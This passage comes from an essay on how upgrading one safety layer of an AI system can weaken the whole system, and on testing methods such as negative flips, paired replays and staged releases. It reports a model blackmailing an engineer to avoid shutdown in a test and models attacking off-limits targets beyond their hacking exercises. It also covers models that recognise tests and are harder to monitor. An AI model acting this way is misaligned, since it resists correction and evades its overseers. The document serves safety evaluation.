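Anthropic seems aware of the issue, because its card has a section on how the fallback affects the model's behaviour. But the arrangement can change between system cards. An August 2026 update to the biology safeguards cut the number of biology queries going to a less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Such an update changes how the product behaves even if the main model stays the same, so a developer needs to repeat its tests of the whole system when it changes any layer.

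Tests before release can't show how people will use a product once it seems safer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. This wider use could raise total harm even if the safeguards work as intended.

### Weaknesses that training methods share

Safety engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it as a core principle and that Google DeepMind cites it as a protection against misuse. The layers add much less protection if they tend to fail together.

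Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which a method might fail. The table counts the conditions that they think would threaten each method:

| Method | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings | 5 | 0 |
| Training on another AI's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Using a weaker system to train a stronger one | 6 | 0 |
| Having two AIs debate before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
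| Editing the model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| Building an AI that explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Having a person split tasks into parts for AIs | 2 | 0 |

The first three methods fit easily into the way companies already train models, and they share five weaknesses. All three could fail if AI abilities advance too far or too suddenly, if a model learns early in training to pretend to be safe, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. None of them prevents a model from misbehaving widely after later training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code. They also assume that a model will safely apply what it learned in training to new situations. This assumption is the most widely shared weakness, because only the AI that does not act avoids it.

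Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with editing internal representations, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. They also like the two methods at the bottom of the table, but expect companies to avoid them because they would produce less capable systems or cost too much.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table and discussion are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion between AIs are problems for the method of splitting tasks. Two methods that share a condition may still fail on different requests. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, which they consider promising because it works so differently from training.

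Still, it suggests that developers should be careful how they count layers. A model that has gone through three kinds of safety training may have closer to one layer of protection than three. If a developer replaced one of those methods with another that scored better but shared more weaknesses with the rest, testing each method separately would show the improvement but not the additional shared weaknesses.

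### When training suits the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety score at Anthropic that improved much more than safety did. The score came from a test in which a model faces a fictional dilemma and can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

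The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. Surprisingly, the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced better examples, in which the AI was more likely to discuss its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after this kind of training. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

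The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model improved just as much on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it also did better on the audits. The dilemma test was therefore a useful measure as long as the training data wasn't too similar to it.

Narrow training did not make the model less safe in these experiments, so this was not a reversal. Narrow training could lead to one if a developer saw the 1% figure and decided the model needed less monitoring.

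Results can also vary between tests even when no model has been trained on them. OpenAI gave its models, including Sol and Astra, very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But in simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero in its test is limited evidence about other tasks.

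### Models that notice they are in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 30% of tests, it will score 7%. A new version that recognises half of them will score 5%, even if it behaves no better in ordinary use. If that 10% had risen to 12%, the new version would score 6% and still look safer than the old one.

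Newer models seem to notice tests more often. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not strong evidence that the model was safe, partly because of these remarks and partly because Apollo had only three days to test it.

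Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because readers need this information to decide how far to trust the audit.

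It is less clear whether safety training causes the rise, because the newer models are also more capable, which could explain it just as well. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about its grading or monitoring slightly more often as training went on, but the increase varied between sets of training data, and OpenAI was not testing the effect of safety training in particular. Training on scenarios that resemble safety tests, as Kutasov and colleagues did at first, could plausibly teach a model to recognise such tests. Finding out would require training two otherwise identical models, one with those scenarios and one without.

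OpenAI tried to check whether test awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. It had Astra and Sol each redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned that it might be in a test, the fall was 57%. Awareness that the models put into words therefore does not explain the improvement. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its conclusions are limited by the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

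### The reply that developers test the whole system

A developer could fairly object that it does not base release decisions on separate tests. OpenAI's automated attacks targeted Astra and its safeguards together, and one part of them used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. Tests with jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models showed no sign that Astra's protection had weakened. Four outside firms also attacked the protected system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

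The best evidence comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. It sent the same kinds of biology requests to the protected versions of both models. Astra's version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol's. It also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Because the test compared whole systems and the newer one, Astra's, did better, it is good evidence against a reversal for requests like these.

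A search for jailbreaks tests whether attackers can find a serious weakness, but it doesn't measure how often harm gets through. In the example of 1,000 requests, a search might find no serious jailbreak in either version and so miss the rise from 2 to 5.

SecureBio's test counts how many harmful requests a model answers, without measuring how dangerous each answer is. The share answered fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%. If the more capable model's answers were on average more than twice as harmful, the total harm would still have risen. There is no particular reason to think they were, but the refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell.

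OpenAI's comparison of coding tasks used the monitor both as a safeguard and to judge the results, so the comparison could not count failures the monitor missed. If a new model's failures are harder for the monitor to recognise, the number of flags falls whether or not the model has become safer. The developer would need people, or a check that works differently, to examine a sample of the work the monitor had passed.

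### Whether it has happened to a deployed system

No public case clearly shows that improving one layer of a deployed AI system made the whole system less safe. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users, comes close, but the cause of the flattery is unproven and most of the changes were not safeguards.

Another incident in 2026 involved Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and began with earlier OpenAI models working on difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using in its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the incident happened because safeguards were missing, not because one had been improved.

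Astra is the closest we have to a current example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, and Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may also be harder to monitor. A reversal could begin this way, with alignment improving while monitoring catches a smaller share of the remaining misbehavior.

In the coding comparison, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, so Astra misbehaved more often than Sol only if the monitor was less than 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. For example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved more only if the monitor caught less than 42% of Astra's. OpenAI measured the loss of monitorability on other tasks, so its results do not apply directly to this calculation. But Astra also did better than Sol in several tests that were based on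 the models' actions and did not depend on this monitor, so Astra probably did not make OpenAI's system less safe overall.

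## Tests that compare the whole system before and after a change

A developer can begin checking for a reversal with little effort by running the old and new versions of a component on the same cases and listing every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Researchers call these cases negative flips. A developer cannot identify them from error rates alone.

In the earlier example of two filters screening 1,000 dangerous inputs, the new first filter misses 50 instead of 100. If the old filter also missed all 50, there are no negative flips. If they are the same 50 that the unchanged second filter misses, 45 are negative flips, because the old filter missed only 5 of them.

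In a coherent system where nothing else has changed, an input can newly get through only if it is a negative flip. The developer therefore needs to test the other layers only where the two versions disagree:

change in harmful cases = negative flips that the other layers miss − positive flips that the other layers miss.

A positive flip is a case that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. If the new filter and the unchanged filter miss the same 50 inputs, the unchanged filter misses all 45 negative flips and none of the 95 positive ones, so 45 more inputs get past both filters than before the change. This test takes 1,000 runs of the new filter but only 140 of the unchanged one, which needs to run only on the flips. The method cannot detect changes in how people use the system, and it covers only the kinds of case in the test set.

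### How often new versions make new mistakes

Negative flips are common even between equally accurate versions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random weights they started from. Both were 78.3% accurate, but replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on an estimated 5.2% of pictures.

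Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, recommend reporting two scores whenever a model changes:

- **Backward trust compatibility** is Bansal and colleagues' measure, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.
- **Backward error compatibility** is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made.

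The trust score alone can mislead when both versions are accurate. Suppose the old version fails on 100 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails on 10 others. The trust score is 98.9%, but the error score is 0 because all 10 failures are new. They may be failures that no other layer was built to catch.

Srivastava and colleagues simulated a system for detecting fake receipts to show how a more accurate component could make the whole system worse. One model reads the characters on a receipt, and the system then looks for known fake company names, such as "Nlke" with a lower-case L. Retraining on more data, some of it mislabelled, raised the model's overall accuracy from 64% to 77%. But its accuracy on the lower-case L fell from 77% to 17%, and the estimated chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%.

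Checking accuracy separately for each category would have revealed that problem, but this check does not always work. In another experiment, the researchers mislabelled some reviews of comedy films. At some levels of mislabelling, the new model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. A list of negative flips would show the drop in accuracy on comedies even if nobody had thought to check them. But a low score doesn't prove that an update does harm, because the affected cases may rarely arise in real use.

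Language models are harder to compare because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of a small Llama model 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. On 425 questions, the success rate differed between the versions by more than chance would explain. A comparison of single answers missed 179 of these, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were probably noise.

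Cacioli found that three answers per question were enough to measure accuracy fairly reliably. Detecting rare harmful answers takes more, because a model that complies with a dangerous request one time in ten will give three safe answers in a row 73% of the time.

### Training a new version to keep what worked

Developers can also train a new version to produce fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a penalty for departing from the old version's outputs, and makes it larger on examples that the old version got right. If L is the usual penalty for wrong answers and D is the distance between the two versions' outputs, training minimises

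L + (1 + 5r)·D,

where r is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. The penalty for departing from a correct answer is therefore six times as large.

With two versions of the same small classifier, this cut negative flips from 6.4% of pictures to 2.4%, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. When the new version was a larger and better network, it lost more accuracy, about a sixth of its gain. Averaging 16 networks for each version reduced flips to 1.7% and also improved accuracy, but needed about 16 times as much computing to run.

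Fewer flips, meaning inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, do not guarantee a safer system, because the remaining flips could be exactly those that other layers miss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also lose resistance to attack on particular inputs. The new version may answer an ordinary input correctly but fail when an attacker alters it, even though the old version resisted the same attack.

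Another option is to keep the old version and send it the cases on which the new one seems likely to go wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, in updates to small language models. No sign worked best for every task and update. They then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The old model got some of these questions wrong when the new one would have got them right, so only one of the three examples they describe showed a clear net gain.

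### Replaying the same cases through both systems

If several components have changed, or if nobody is sure that the system is coherent, the developer has to run the complete system. A paired replay takes five steps:

1. Collect cases from ordinary use, add some difficult ones, and record where each came from.
2. Run every case through the complete old system and the complete new one, with all the layers switched on.
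3. Have someone who does not know which system produced an outcome judge how harmful it is.
4. Count the cases that have become harmful and the cases that have become safe.
5. Rerun the newly harmful cases with one layer at a time restored to its old version, to find out which change let them through.

Comparing the whole system before and after a change can reveal layers that now fail together, later models that handle improved inputs badly, and new training that has weakened old protections. It requires two runs and two judgements for every case.

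The judges should record refusals separately. A refusal counts as harmless, so a version that refuses more can look safer even if the answers it gives are no better. According to *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

Replay works less well for conversations, because the user's recorded replies respond to what the old model wrote. The developer can stop the replay where the new model answers differently, or have a person or another model play the user from there. Playing the user takes longer, and the result depends on how closely the substitute behaves like a real user.

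Developers need to test any monitor separately against the new component's own failures. They let the monitor record its alarms without acting on them, collect the cases where the new component fails dangerously, and count how many triggered an alarm early enough to help. Terrosi and colleagues did this for each version of their simulated car.

Good components produce few failures to count. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier stops 18 of 20 harmful answers, so its true coverage could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Attacking the component produces more failures, but they may not be the kinds that occur in ordinary use.

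### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose harm gets through the old system in a share p₁ of cases and through the new one in a share p₂. If the testers use separate cases for each version, the number they need for each is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The table applies this to several comparisons:

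| Comparison | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.2% against 0.5%, separate cases | 6,100 |
| 0.02% against 0.05%, separate cases | 61,000 |
| 0.2% against 0.5%, same cases, all old failures remain | 2,600 |
| 8% against 23%, hard cases only | 90 |

When harm is ten times rarer, testers need ten times as many cases. A test that finds no harm can still miss a low rate of it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand cases without harm therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases.

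*Enmo Safety* (2026), which describes an external safeguard for language models, shows how small such tests can be. A program proposed changes to the safeguard, and a gate accepted or rejected them by comparing cases scored under both versions. One accepted change cut the unsafe rate from 1.1% to zero, and the gate rejected two others that would have raised it to 2.2% and 3.3%. Those rates are consistent with one, two and three failures in about 90 cases. If so, the true unsafe rate could still be about 3.3% even when the test finds no failures.

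Testing both versions on the same cases helps if they tend to fail on the same ones, because the shared failures cancel out, but it has almost no benefit if the versions fail independently. The comparison depends only on the cases whose outcome changes. If the update makes no difference to safety, each of these is as likely to have become harmful as to have become safe. If six cases change, the chance that all six become harmful or all six become safe is then only one in 32.

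Testing only hard requests reduces the number of tests needed much further. Suppose 2% of requests are hard, and the old system fails on 8% of those and 0.04% of the rest, or about 0.2% overall. If the new system fails on 23% of the hard requests and still 0.04% of the rest, it fails on about 0.5% overall. About 90 hard requests would reveal the difference, compared with 6,100 from the usual mix.

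But a test that uses only hard cases would miss a change in the other 98% of requests. If the failure rate on those requests rose from 0.04% to 0.4%, the overall rate would almost triple. Testers should therefore add a random sample of ordinary cases and weight each group by how often it occurs in real use. Errors in those weights will make the overall estimate inaccurate.

Choosing cases because the old version failed on them also favours the new one. In Cacioli's comparison, the old Llama answered each of 454 questions correctly no more than two times in ten. The new version did reliably better on 163 of these and reliably worse on none, even though it did worse on many other questions. Scores that were already near zero had little room to fall. A fairer test would choose hard cases by their subject or include failures of both versions.

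A small test will often miss a real increase in safety failures, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that an update is safe. The developer should decide before the test how large an increase would be unacceptable, and release the update only if the confidence interval excludes an increase that large.

### How two regulators judge a change

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges many changes to a nuclear plant by their effect on the whole plant. Its guidance document *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes that need the commission's approval. The owner uses a model of the plant to recalculate the core-damage frequency, the expected rate of severe damage to the reactor's core. The model includes equipment failures, staff mistakes, and hazards such as fires and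 floods.

| Calculated increase, per reactor per year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early are ten times stricter. The NRC treats all these figures as approximate.

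Even if the calculated increase in risk is small, approval also requires the owner to examine each layer of defence and ask whether the change could let one cause disable several components or make the operators' work harder. The NRC requires this because the model may leave out failures that nobody has thought of. It also expects owners to track the cumulative effect of changes, since ten changes that each add slightly less than 1 in 1,000,000 would together add almost 1 in 100,000. After the change, the owner must monitor its effects.

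This is closer to a direct test for reversals than anything AI developers are required to do, but core damage is too rare to count, so the risk has to be calculated from a model. A model without NOT gates, for example, could never show that a more reliable pump would cause a leak. AI developers would also struggle to build a comparable model of their own systems, because they have much less data on how their layers fail together.

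The FDA has a different system for medical devices that use AI, which manufacturers may want to update often. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects.

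*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the guidance by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls such changes pre-authorised because the manufacturer can make them without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that some changes still need a new application, and that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones do.

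Agreeing on the tests in advance makes it harder for a manufacturer to pick a test because the new version does well on it. But the tests can show that an improved component has made the whole system less safe only if they measure the right outcome. For example, testing a mammography program on stored images would not show whether radiologists had started to trust its low scores too much.

### When people respond to the change

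A replay cannot show how people will react to a new version, because the recorded cases contain their reactions to the old one. The developer has to give the new version to some people and compare them with others who still have the old one.

In a staged release, the developer might start with 1% of users, chosen at random, and compare them with another random 1% on the old version. If harm does not rise beyond a limit set in advance, the new version goes to 10% of users and then to everyone. Random selection means both groups face the same season, news and attackers. The hospitals that compared deaths before and after installing computerised ordering lacked this safeguard. Each stage also limits how many people a bad update can hurt.

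The comparison should count harm per person as well as per use, since people may use a safer product more often. The trial must also last long enough for habits to change. For example, reviewers may check a new program's work carefully for a month before they begin to trust it.

When people are the layer in question, the developer should randomise reviewers or whole hospitals rather than individual cases. A reviewer who saw both versions at random could not form separate habits for each. However, cases that share a reviewer provide less information than independent ones. If each reviewer handles m cases and the correlation between outcomes for the same reviewer is ρ, the trial needs

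1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many cases. With 20 reviewers, 500 cases each and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about 6, so 10,000 cases are worth about 1,700 independent ones. Adding more reviewers helps much more than giving the same reviewers more cases.

Developers who check the results repeatedly and stop at the first alarming one will get more false alarms than those who check once. Ten equally spaced checks at the usual 5% significance level raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Statisticians can correct for this, but a developer may reasonably accept some unnecessary delays from false alarms to avoid missing real harm.

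A staged release is the wrong way to look for catastrophic harm, because even one case would be unacceptable. It also cannot detect a rival developer's response to the release, since that response affects both the users who have the new version and those who don't.

### Whether full retesting is too slow

Terrosi and colleagues concluded that developers need to reassess a learned component and its monitor together at every change, and acknowledged that this is much more work than testing them separately. A company that adjusts a classifier every few days cannot run a trial each time. Delaying a safer update also does harm. For example, if the old version lets through ten harmful answers a week and the new one would let through four, testing for four weeks allows 24 harmful answers that an immediate release would have prevented.

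One alternative is to define more precisely what each component must do, so that developers can replace it without retesting everything else. As Wu and colleagues note, machine-learning models rarely have the explicit specification this requires, but developers can specify simple things such as units and the range of permitted values. That would prevent a confusion between metres and feet, but it wouldn't prevent a new detector from missing pedestrians that the old one detected.

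Limiting the change itself can sometimes give a stronger guarantee than testing. A company with a new classifier for dangerous requests can keep the old one running and block whatever either of them would block. The pair then stops every request that the old one would have stopped, but it also raises more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair could wrongly block up to 2%. The guarantee also assumes that the extra blocks don't affect the rest of the system. They could send more people to a weaker fallback model, or give human reviewers more flags than they can examine properly.

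A developer can also reject some changes without testing them. The program in *Enmo Safety* rejected five proposals before scoring them, four because they contained wording that would have weakened safety. This saves time, but it stops only the dangers that someone has already thought of.

The objection therefore justifies skipping some tests at some updates, but it is a weak reason to stop comparing whole systems. Developers can automatically count negative flips and replay a fixed set of cases, even for small updates. Trying new attacks and releasing in stages make more sense when a developer replaces the main model or changes what a safeguard does. The developer should also do both before removing one layer because another has improved.
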